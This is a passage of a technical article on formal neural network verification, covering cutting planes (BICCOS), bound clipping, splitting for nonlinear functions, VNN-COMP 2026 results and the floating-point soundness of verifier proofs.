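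$$f\ \ge\ 2.5-2s_1-2s_2+2(s_1+s_2-1)\ =\ 0.5 .$$

This bound covers every input that satisfies the cut, and the search has already dealt with the inputs that don't. The single cut has therefore ruled out the other three activation patterns at once.

GCP-CROWN originally took its cuts from a commercial mixed-integer solver running alongside the search. This works for small networks. In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) found that it reduced the average number of regions on one CIFAR-10 network from 63,810 to 28,559. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet networks with millions of weights, the solver could not finish its first linear program within the 200-second limit, so it supplied no cuts, and running it slowed the verifier.

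### Cuts from regions already ruled out

Zhou and colleagues therefore take cuts from the search itself. Their method is called BICCOS, for "branch-and-bound inferred cuts with constraint strengthening". When the search rules out a region, the splits that define it cannot all hold in a counterexample. If $A$ contains the neurons fixed as active there and $I$ those fixed as inactive, this gives

$$\sum_{j\in A}s_j-\sum_{j\in I}s_j\ \le\ |A|-1 .$$

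For example, let the region have neurons 1 and 2 active and neuron 3 inactive. The cut is

$$s_1+s_2-s_3\le1 .$$

Of the eight possible patterns, only $(1,1,0)$ breaks it, since the left side is then 2.

In this form, the cut does not help the search that produced it, because every other region in the tree has at least one of the three neurons fixed the other way. If neuron 2 is inactive, for instance, the cut becomes $s_1-s_3\le1$, which always holds.

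BICCOS gets round this by dropping splits that the proof didn't need. Suppose the bound is still positive without the split on neuron 2. The cut becomes

$$s_1-s_3\le0,$$

so in any counterexample, neuron 3 must be active whenever neuron 1 is. This excludes two patterns instead of one, and it also applies where neuron 2 is inactive. If the search fixes neuron 1 as active there, the cut forces $s_3=1$. It can also tighten the bound before the search has split either neuron, because it excludes fractional values such as $s_1=0.6$ and $s_3=0.1$. According to Zhou and colleagues, this is the advantage over verifiers that borrow conflict learning from logic solvers, which use what they learn to avoid branches but can't use it efficiently to tighten the bounds elsewhere.

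To shorten a cut, BICCOS drops the splits with zero multipliers that raised the bound least when the search made them. It then recomputes the bound for the resulting larger region and adds the shorter cut only if the bound is still positive. It explores the tree level by level because shallow regions give shorter cuts. It can also grow several shallow trees before the main search, because a cut from one tree is valid in all of them.

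The table shows the percentage of images proved robust as Zhou and colleagues added these parts. The automatic version decides for each problem whether to grow several trees and whether to add cuts from the solver.

| Network | β-CROWN | Solver's cuts | BICCOS cuts | BICCOS, several trees | BICCOS, automatic | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
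| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 42.5 | 47.5 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 48.5 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 54.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 84.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 78.5 |

Most of the gain came from the inferred cuts. Growing several trees changed the result by at most one point in these rows, and lowered it on CIFAR-100, although Zhou and colleagues say it "significantly boosts performance". Where the solver can handle the network, its cuts complement the inferred ones. Some of these gains may depend on the machine or settings. *Clip-and-Verify* reports a rerun of BICCOS with the same time limit on a different GPU, which proved 51.0 per cent on CNN-B-Adv instead of 54.5.

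On the CIFAR-10 network CNN-A-Adv, the average number of regions fell from 63,810 with β-CROWN to 18,614 with BICCOS cuts and 9,903 with the automatic version. On CNN-A-Mix-4, the average rose from 1,566 to 26,609 with BICCOS cuts. These averages cover only the problems that each method solved, so a method that solves more hard problems can have a higher average.

Strengthening the cuts takes 3 to 20 seconds in total on a hard problem, and growing several trees takes another 2 to 10 seconds. That time is wasted on an image that β-CROWN can verify in a second or two. A short time limit can also end the search before the cuts have any effect.

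### Clipping the input box and the hidden ranges

β-CROWN usually keeps the hidden ranges it computed before the first split. *Clip-and-Verify* updates them in each region without another backward pass.

Before the search, back-substitution has already bounded each hidden neuron by linear functions of the input. Suppose the lower one for some neuron is $g^{\top}x+h\le z$. If a split requires $z\le0$, every input in that half satisfies

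$$g^{\top}x+h\le0 .$$

The verifier can use this inequality in two ways. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box to the smallest box containing all the inputs that satisfy the inequality, then re-evaluates the stored linear bounds over that box. Complete clipping uses the inequality directly to tighten the range of a chosen neuron.

An example from the paper has $x_1$ between −1 and 2, $x_2$ between −2 and 1, and

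$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2),\qquad z_1=x_1-7x_2+6,\qquad z_2=5x_1-x_2-7 .$$

Over the whole box, $z_1$ runs from −2 to 22 and $z_2$ from −13 to 5, so both neurons are unstable. If the first neuron is inactive, then $x_1-7x_2+6\le0$. Since $x_2$ is at most 1, this means $x_1$ is at most 1, and since $x_1$ is at least −1, $x_2$ is at least 5/7. Over this smaller box, $z_2$ is at most about −2.7, so the second neuron is also inactive and $f$ is exactly 0.

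Complete clipping gives a slightly better range. Because $z_1\le0$, subtracting $5z_1$ from $z_2$ can only raise it:

$$z_2\ \le\ z_2-5z_1\ =\ 34x_2-37\ \le\ -3 .$$

The multiplier 5 is the best possible here. For a single inequality, the bound is a piecewise linear function of the multiplier, with a corner wherever an input's coefficient reaches zero. The program sorts the corners and stops at the one where the slope changes sign. With several splits, it adjusts one multiplier at a time, which may miss the best combination but always gives a valid bound.

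Without the new range, the second neuron would still need the upper line for the range −13 to 5. The bound on $f$ in this half would be −5 without multipliers and about −2.8 with the best β-CROWN multiplier for the output. The multiplier leads to the right inputs, but the upper line is still too loose.

Both kinds of clipping are faster than the alternatives. On a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, recomputing the hidden bounds could take 10 seconds per region, while evaluating the stored bounds over a new box took 0.3 seconds. On a small network, one round of complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds. The commercial solver Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds for the same round and reached similar accuracy.

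The table shows what clipping added to β-CROWN on image networks. The averages again cover only the images each version proved robust.

| Network | Proved robust | Average regions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 42.0% → 43.0% | 6,109 → 4,462 | 4.00 s → 4.24 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.0% → 49.0% | 7,256 → 4,951 | 8.25 s → 7.54 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5% → 63.0% | 1,536 → 153 | 8.15 s → 6.59 s |
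| Tiny ImageNet | 67.5% → 70.0% | 831 → 188 | 8.65 s → 9.48 s |

On CIFAR-100, clipping reduced the number of regions by 90 per cent but the time by only a fifth. On Tiny ImageNet, the average time rose, although part of the rise may come from the extra images, which are probably harder. With both clipping and cuts, the verifier proved 65.5 per cent of the CIFAR-100 images and 72.0 per cent of the Tiny ImageNet images, compared with 60.5 and 69.0 per cent for BICCOS alone in the same tests.

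Complete clipping is worth doing only for some neurons. On CNN-A-Mix, clipping all of them reduced the average number of regions to 1,882, but it increased the time to 8.23 seconds and made the verifier time out on one image it could otherwise prove. *Clip-and-Verify* therefore uses the BaBSR intercept score to pick a few neurons in each layer. In a test on Tiny ImageNet, clipping the 20 best-scoring neurons per layer produced 342 regions and took 15.1 seconds, while clipping every neuron produced 278 regions and took 22.7 seconds. Clipping 20 neurons chosen at random produced 381 regions and took 18.1 seconds.

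### Splitting curves and products

A ReLU bends only at zero, so a search splits its input range there. Other functions need other split points. For a sine whose input runs from 0 to $2\pi$, splitting at $\pi$ separates the hump from the trough, whereas splitting at 0 doesn't divide the range at all. A product $xy$ has two inputs, and the search can split the range of either.

GenBaB, the method in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024), allows any split point and operations with any number of inputs. It bounds each operation with the existing linear rules. The best split point depends on the function and its range. Finding it for every neuron in every region would be slow, so GenBaB computes good split points in advance and looks them up during the search. To choose which neuron to split, it uses linear bounds it already has to estimate the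 gain from each split, which avoids a full backward pass for each candidate.

These splits reduce the looseness but never remove it. The lower plane for a product differs from $xy$ by $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)$, which is at most the product of the two ranges' widths. If $x$ and $y$ both range from −1 to 1, the gap can be as large as 4. One split halves this maximum to 2, and ten splits along a branch reduce it to about 0.004. The search tree for a network of curves or products therefore has no leaves where the bound is sure to be exact, and the search can go on indefinitely if the true minimum is zero.

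### Controllers with few inputs

A controller for a physical system may have only four or six inputs, such as positions, angles and speeds. With so few inputs, splitting the input box shrinks the range of every neuron at once, and works for any activation function. These networks are also small, so a GPU can process very large batches. With layers of 50 neurons, the coefficients for bounding every neuron in a layer over 50,000 boxes take only 0.5 GB of memory.

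Clipping helps here because even a bound that fails over the whole box may prove the property in part of it. In the main example, the first linear bound was $0.5-x_1$, which is positive wherever $x_1<0.5$. The verifier can clip that part off and keep only the strip from $x_1=0.5$ to 1. Over the strip, both pre-activations lie between −0.5 and 2, and the new bound is

$$f\ \ge\ 1.7-1.6x_1\ \ge\ 0.1 .$$

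Two bounds have proved the property without any split.

*Clip-and-Verify* tested this on three sets of problems from the verification competition. The lsnc problems involve checking controllers using a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that must keep falling as the system runs. If it falls everywhere in a suitable set of states, the system will settle down. The ACAS Xu networks are for aircraft collision avoidance, and the nn4sys networks replace parts of computer systems, such as database indexes. The table gives the total number of regions and the total time.

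| Method | lsnc | ACAS Xu | nn4sys |
|---|---|---|---|
| no clipping | 142.3 million, 115 s | 7.2 million, 281 s | 4.4 million, 1,581 s |
| clip the box | 92.4 million, 99 s | 3.1 million, 151 s | 2.7 million, 1,194 s |
| split first, then clip the box | 66.4 million, 98 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s |
| clip hidden ranges as well | 5.3 million, 84 s | 1.5 million, 169 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

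On lsnc, full clipping reduced the number of regions by 96 per cent but the total time by only 27 per cent. The time per region therefore rose about twentyfold, though some of the total is start-up time that no method can reduce. On nn4sys, clipping the hidden ranges as well as the box removed few additional regions and more than doubled the time.

On ACAS Xu, nearly all the time saved by box clipping came from two problems. One took 19.2 seconds without clipping and 2.7 seconds with it. The other timed out at about two minutes without clipping and took 9.2 seconds with it. On the remaining problems, box clipping almost halved the average number of regions, from 12,615 to 6,759, but the average time stayed at 1.0 seconds.

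The gains were much larger on three harder control tasks, each with a limit of three days. One is a cart that balances a pole, and the other two are a drone flying in a vertical plane, the second over a larger set of starting states. The *Clip-and-Verify* slides give these times:

| Task | No clipping | Clip the box | Clip hidden ranges as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| cart and pole | 1,602 s | 484 s | 142 s |
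| drone | timed out | 209,504 s | 78,818 s |
| drone, larger set | timed out | timed out | 104,614 s |

For the first drone task, the search went through 2.6 billion regions with box clipping and 1.1 billion with full clipping. Both searches processed 13,000 to 14,000 regions a second, so tightening the hidden ranges added no noticeable time per region, and the search time fell roughly in proportion to the number of regions. With full clipping, the proof still took 22 hours for a system with six inputs.

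## What these methods proved in the 2026 verification competition

Most of the results so far come from developers who tested their own tools on problems they chose. VNN-COMP is a more independent measure because its organisers run all the tools on the same problems. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track in July 2026. Of the 209 it did not solve, 199 came from six image-classification benchmarks.

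### Rules and scores

The organisers ran every tool on Amazon cloud machines. Each team could choose one of three equally priced machines. Ten of the 13 tools used one with 32 virtual processor cores and an A10G GPU with 24 GB of memory. The other three used one with 64 virtual cores and no GPU.

A benchmark is a set of related instances, and whoever proposes it sets the time limits. These limits ranged from 20 seconds for each sentence-classification problem to an average of 20 minutes for the largest image network. Within the limit, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, regardless of speed.

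The organisers then express each tool's points on a benchmark as a percentage of the best tool's points and add up the percentages. The regular track had 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 2,400. A benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. The table shows eight of the 13 tools.

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved | Main way of bounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
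| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | linear relaxations |
| vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | linear relaxations, zonotopes, star sets |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | zonotopes |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | linear relaxations |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 | star sets |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1,776 | zonotopes |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2,048 | linear relaxations |
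| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | linear relaxations, no splitting |

α,β-CROWN had the best or joint best result on 21 of the 24 benchmarks, and solved every instance on 13 of them. It also won the extended track, a smaller set of six benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants had voted to include, with the maximum of 600 points.

Some gaps in the scores come from very few instances. Of the 65 points between α,β-CROWN and vibecheck, 39 came from 14 extra counterexamples on a traffic-sign benchmark. NeuralSAT proved more properties than PyRAT but finished behind it because 94 wrong answers reduced its score on two benchmarks to zero. The totals of solved instances instead depend too heavily on one large benchmark, safeNLP, which supplies almost a third of the instances and more than half of α,β-CROWN's counterexamples.

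### Linear relaxations and zonotopes

PyRAT and CORA do most of their bounding with zonotopes. A zonotope describes each quantity as a fixed number plus multiples of shared unknowns, each of which lies between −1 and 1. In the two-neuron example from earlier sections, the inputs are two such unknowns, $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the pre-activations are $e_1+e_2$ and $e_1-e_2$. Each unstable ReLU then adds an unknown of its own, because its output may lie anywhere between two parallel lines:

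$$\hat z_1=\tfrac12(e_1+e_2)+\tfrac12+\tfrac12e_3,\qquad \hat z_2=\tfrac12(e_1-e_2)+\tfrac12+\tfrac12e_4 .$$

Subtracting both from 2.5 gives

$$f=1.5-e_1-\tfrac12e_3-\tfrac12e_4\ \ge\ -0.5 ,$$

the same bound as back-substitution. The $e_2$ terms cancel because both neurons refer to the same unknown.

This standard zonotope rule uses the same parallel lines as Wong and Kolter, so it has no free lower slope to tune, but it computes the range of every neuron in a single forward pass. NNV uses star sets, which add linear constraints on the unknowns. These constraints tighten the bounds, but computing the bounds exactly requires linear programs.

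PyRAT combines its zonotopes with branch and bound, splitting inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. It produced 80 per cent as many proofs as α,β-CROWN. NeuralSAT uses conflict learning, a technique from logic solvers, and solves its linear programs with a commercial solver. Ladner and colleagues conclude that, as in the previous year, the best tools combine GPU linear bound propagation with branch and bound.

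### A verifier written by an AI coding tool

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that a person describes what the software should do and an AI writes the code. They say it combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and tuned slopes in the style of α-CROWN. It also has a GPU branch-and-bound solver that they describe as "maybe new".

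The tool solved 56 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN, which builds on work going back to 2018, and it gave no wrong answers. It matched or beat α,β-CROWN on 15 of the 24 benchmarks. It trailed most on the traffic signs and on a benchmark of hard image problems, where it solved 33 instances and α,β-CROWN solved 38.

This is good evidence that an AI coding tool can help experts build a strong verifier quickly, but weaker evidence of what a newcomer could do. Bak is one of the competition's two general chairs, according to VNN-COMP's website, and had already written another verifier, nnenum. In 2026, nnenum came eleventh with 1,378 instances solved, although it ran without a GPU and covered about half as many benchmarks. Many of the benchmarks, along with the α,β-CROWN code and papers, were public before Wehbe and Bak started, so they had a clear target and a published method to build on.

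### What searching adds

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered SuperSimple to find out how far simple techniques can go. The tool first runs a PGD attack to look for a counterexample. If the attack fails, it computes CROWN bounds and then α-CROWN bounds over the whole input set, and it gives up if neither proves the property. It never splits a region. It uses the same library as α,β-CROWN, auto_LiRPA, which makes comparing the two more informative.

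SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 per cent as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27 per cent as many. Search therefore seems to matter much more for proofs than for counterexamples. The 85 per cent is partly due to safeNLP, where each tool found 662 counterexamples. On the other benchmarks, SuperSimple found 345 and α,β-CROWN found 520. The largest difference was on SoundnessBench, where α,β-CROWN found 45 and SuperSimple found none. The designers of that benchmark hid counterexamples from attacks such as PGD.

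The 27 per cent figure probably understates what bounds can prove without splitting. SuperSimple ran without a GPU and has results on only 16 of the 24 benchmarks. On those 16, α,β-CROWN proved 1,607 properties, so SuperSimple's share rises to 34 per cent. In two of these benchmarks, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the designers had removed every image whose property plain CROWN could prove. Leaving these two out raises the share to 41 per cent.

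α,β-CROWN also differs from SuperSimple in more than splitting, since it uses cutting planes and, for small networks, a mixed-integer solver. Bright is a useful intermediate case. It is a new verifier from the University of Kent that combines GPU bound propagation with branch and bound, and it is still under development. The table shows the number of properties proved on the nine benchmarks where all three tools have results.

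| Benchmark | Instances | SuperSimple | Bright | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 186 | 54 | 133 | 139 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 1,080 | 161 | 278 | 418 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 60 | 14 | 59 | 59 |
| SAT ReLU (logic formulas) | 100 | 31 | 50 | 50 |
| ReLUSplitter (altered networks) | 120 | 28 | 58 | 96 |
| MalBeWare (malware) | 150 | 120 | 120 | 121 |
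| CORA (images) | 180 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 200 | 0 | 89 | 127 |
| Tiny ImageNet (images) | 200 | 0 | 104 | 139 |
| all nine | 2,276 | 429 | 914 | 1,174 |

Bright proved more than twice as many properties as SuperSimple, and α,β-CROWN proved about 28 per cent more than Bright. Hardware explains part of the gap between Bright and SuperSimple, because Bright had a GPU. But it can hardly explain the gap on the smallest networks, because a safeNLP network has only one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and a CPU can bound that in well under the 20-second limit.

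Search added almost nothing on MalBeWare. Kaulen intended SuperSimple to expose benchmarks like this one, which have become too easy to show differences between modern verifiers.

### Where the search runs out of time

Kaulen also proposed a benchmark of six convolutional networks, which he trained to be both accurate and provably robust using a recent method that combines adversarial examples with interval bounds. He then ran α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

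| Data and $\varepsilon$ | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

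In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 properties timed out, or about 5 per cent. These timeouts alone took about 35 days of machine time.

Because of the timeouts, we can't tell which of the first two networks is more robust. If all the undecided images are robust, the wide network is robust on 74.61 per cent of images and the narrower one on 72.62 per cent. If none are, the narrower network leads by almost six points. The wide network is more accurate on unaltered images, but a developer who needs a guarantee would have to choose the narrower one or wait for a better verifier.

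The networks with the largest $\varepsilon$ had the fewest timeouts, even though a larger $\varepsilon$ makes more neurons unstable in a fixed network. Each of these networks was trained for its own $\varepsilon$, and training for a larger one probably made the networks easier to bound but much less accurate.

The competition used ten images per network: two that α,β-CROWN had previously solved in under 10 seconds, two that had taken it 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three on which it had timed out. In the competition, the time limit averaged six minutes per image. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 images, vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple proved none, but its PGD attack found 11 counterexamples, and no other tool found more.

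### Why the number of parameters says little

The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties. On two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, it left 77 of 200 properties undecided.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Allowed change | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (drone control) | 275 | 6 | a ring-shaped set of states | 80 of 80 |
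| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | a box around versions of one sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 1/255 per pixel | 123 of 200 |
| TLL (lattice networks) | 17,000–67 million | 2 | each input from −2 to 2 | 32 of 32 |
| MetaRoom (indoor camera) | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | a tiny camera movement | 99 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | a small change to the image | 160 of 200 |
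| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | from one pixel to all pixels | 18 of 18 |

More parameters mean more computation and memory for each bound, but the number of regions a search needs depends on how many neurons are unstable and how loose their relaxations are. Some of the VGG16 properties let only one pixel change. Most pre-activations then hardly move, so few neurons can switch between active and inactive, and the network is close to linear over the input set. Keeping the allowed change small has the same effect. In MetaRoom, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, so the proofs cover a very small part of what a robot's camera would see.

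ReLUSplitter, a benchmark by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, isolates the effect of unstable neurons. It rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more of them. For example, suppose a neuron's pre-activation $z$ always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is always active and outputs $z$, but

$$z=2+\mathrm{ReLU}(z-2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2-z)$$

gives the same output using two unstable neurons. The property is just as true as before but harder to prove. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck still solved all 120 instances, some of which are unaltered originals, while PyRAT solved 94 and Bright 82.

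The type of activation also matters. The traffic-sign networks have under two million parameters, but most of their weights are restricted to +1 or −1, and their activations jump between two values instead of changing continuously like a ReLU. No tool proved the property in any of the 45 cases. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of them, showing that the property was false, and the other nine remain open.

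### Comparison with 2025

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Seven tools competed then on 16 regular benchmarks. The machines and the points for each answer were the same in 2026, but the set of benchmarks was larger and the organisers checked counterexamples more strictly.

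PyRAT moved ahead of NeuralSAT in 2026. PyRAT ran without a GPU in 2025 but used one in 2026, which may have helped. Both years' reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, so NeuralSAT may not have changed. Without the penalties for its wrong answers in 2026, NeuralSAT would have come third.

The scores can't show how much the field improved, because they measure each tool against the best one of the same year and the benchmarks change. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed for comparing results across years.

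Longer-term progress is easier to see on ACAS Xu, whose 45 networks and ten properties date from the 2017 Reluplex work. The first attempts to verify them took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances within a 116-second limit.

### Competition results and ordinary use

Teams know most of the networks in advance and can adjust their tools to each benchmark. On its website, VNN-COMP asks proposers to generate instances from a random seed, so teams can't tune to particular images, but they can still tune to particular networks or kinds of property. A user with a new network has to find good settings alone. NeuralSAT's developers say that it needs no such tuning, and it solved 83 per cent as many instances as α,β-CROWN. This result gives some idea of how well an untuned verifier performs, although the two tools also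 differ in other ways.

Participants also propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which ones count. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 in the regular track, and half of its lead over PyRAT came from those seven. This may reflect tuning or a real strength on harder problems. Vibecheck did slightly better than α,β-CROWN on those benchmarks, so the team that proposed them wasn't the only one to do well on them.

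The share of instances solved is also different from verified accuracy. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes the images that CROWN could prove, so it is harder than a random sample. Its designers also kept few images with known adversarial examples, about 18 per cent of the set. The networks were trained with CROWN bounds, which makes them easier to verify than networks trained only for accuracy. Kaulen's run over 60,000 properties avoids the image selection and the tuning, but it also covers only networks trained to be provable.

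## Whether a ruled-out region can be trusted

VNN-COMP 2026 credited α,β-CROWN with 1,982 proofs without anyone checking them step by step. A tool that reports a counterexample has to supply an input that the organisers can run, but to report a proof it only has to answer "unsat", meaning that no counterexample exists. Ladner and colleagues generally count that answer as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

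The proof that rules out a region assumes exact real arithmetic. It can fail in practice because the verifier rounds its numbers, because the deployed network computes something slightly different from the network analysed, or because the verifier has bugs.

### Rounding in the verifier

GPUs usually work in single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits of each number. Let $\delta=2^{-24}$, about 0.00000006. The next single-precision number above 1 is $1+2\delta$, so $1+\delta$ lies exactly halfway between the two, and the standard rule rounds it to 1.

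Suppose the last step of back-substitution adds four terms, $-1$, $-\delta$, $1$ and $\delta/2$:

| Running total | Exact | Single precision |
|---|---|---|
| start with $-1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| subtract $\delta$ | $-1-\delta$ | $-1$ |
| add $1$ | $-\delta$ | $0$ |
| add $\delta/2$ | $-\delta/2$ | $+\delta/2$ |

The true bound is about −0.00000003, but the computed one is about +0.00000003, so the verifier would discard a region that may contain a counterexample. Adding the two small terms first would give the right sign, but GPU libraries order additions for speed.

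Errors can be much larger in long sums. For 10,000 terms whose absolute values add up to 100, the worst-case error in single precision is about 0.06. The actual error is usually far smaller because many of the individual rounding errors cancel.

Branch and bound makes the problem somewhat worse, because the verifier stops tuning a region's bound as soon as it turns positive and so accepts some bounds that are barely above zero. One wrongly discarded region among millions invalidates a proof. Requiring every bound to exceed a threshold such as 0.0001 would catch most of these cases but require more splits, and it guarantees correctness only if the error is known to be smaller than the threshold. Double precision makes the errors hundreds of millions of times smaller, but it doubles the memory use and is far slower on many GPUs. α,β-CROWN can run in either single or double precision.

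### The network that actually runs

Even if a verifier's arithmetic were perfect, its proof would be about an idealised network and might not hold for the deployed one, which also rounds. Suppose a network's last layer adds 16,777,216, 1, −16,777,216 and −0.5, in that order. The exact output is 0.5, so a proof that the idealised network's output is positive would be correct. In single precision, the 1 is lost to rounding when it is added to the first number, and the output is −0.5. On a machine that adds the terms in a different order, the same network may output 0.5.

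Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such extreme weights, but a dishonest supplier could build them in. An ordinary network's output can also differ between machines, though by much smaller amounts, and this matters when the output is close to zero.

One response is to verify the program that implements the network rather than the network's mathematical definition. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides a test set for this approach, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, which contains 912 pieces of C code, from single activation functions to whole networks, each with a safety property. The right answers are known, in some cases because the researchers tested every possible input. Each file includes the libraries it needs, so general software verifiers can analyse it.

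### Planting counterexamples

Verifier bugs are hard to detect on ordinary benchmarks. If one verifier reports a proof and nobody finds a counterexample, the property may be true, or a counterexample may exist but be hard to find.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) avoids this problem by planting counterexamples. The researchers choose certain inputs and train a network to get them wrong while staying correct and robust on most other inputs. The network needs to be robust because a verifier that found a planted input with a quick attack would never use its bounds. If a verifier claims to have proved that such a network has no counterexamples, the claim must be false.

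The benchmark has 26 networks and 206 planted counterexamples. It covers fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers, with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activations. It exposed bugs in the established verifiers α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. The α,β-CROWN team has since proposed versions of it for VNN-COMP. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, every instance in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicated a bug. The 2026 version also included true properties, and five tools proved the same 14.

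A test like this can expose a bug only if the verifier gives an answer. In 2026, PyRAT proved the 14 true properties and found seven counterexamples, with no wrong answers, but it left the other 39 instances undecided.

### Networks built from logic formulas

SAT ReLU, proposed by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, gets known answers without any training. It converts each of 100 random 3-SAT formulas, 50 with a solution and 50 without, into a network with one hidden layer. The formulas have 2 to 100 variables, and each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1.

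The first output is at least 1 when the inputs are all 0 or 1 and satisfy the formula. The second output is there to reject values in between. One way to build it is to add up

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$$

over the inputs. This expression rises from 0 to 0.5 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at $x=1$. The sum is therefore zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample must make the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, so it exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

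α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright gave the right answer on all 100 networks. That is reassuring about their basic search, but it says nothing about their code for convolutions, deep networks or attention. SuperSimple made 14 errors and CORA made one, all on formulas that have a solution.

### The wrong answers of 2026

The competition counted wrong answers and missing counterexamples together. Vibecheck, PyRAT, Bright, NNV and n2v had none in the regular track. The other eight tools had these:

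| Tool | Count | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, the rest spread widely |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shifts, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These figures are a poor measure of false proofs. Agate's developer blames its invalid counterexamples on a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out, which may have nothing to do with Agate's bounds.

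NeuralSAT's errors are harder to interpret. All eight of its SoundnessBench errors are on instances where α,β-CROWN found a valid counterexample, so NeuralSAT either claimed a false proof or returned an invalid counterexample, but the error count doesn't show which. The safeNLP errors have the same two possible explanations. A false proof would be more serious, particularly on safeNLP, where counterexamples are easy to find.

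α,β-CROWN's one error is probably not a false proof. No other tool answered that instance, and the results list its true answer as unknown. Since the organisers normally need a valid counterexample to mark a claimed proof as wrong, the likeliest explanation is that α,β-CROWN returned a counterexample that failed the check.

### Checking a counterexample

That check became stricter in 2026. Before then, a counterexample could violate the constraints by up to a small fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changes the property being checked. Suppose a property covers inputs from 0 to 1, and the network fails only above 1.00001. The property is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, an input of 1.00005 would count as a counterexample. One tool could then prove the property and another refute it, and both could be marked correct.

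Now the input must satisfy the constraints exactly. The organisers run it through a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, on a CPU. If the output also meets the conditions exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it gets full points, but the result can't be used against other tools. This protects a tool whose counterexample is valid in exact arithmetic but comes out slightly differently in the reference run.

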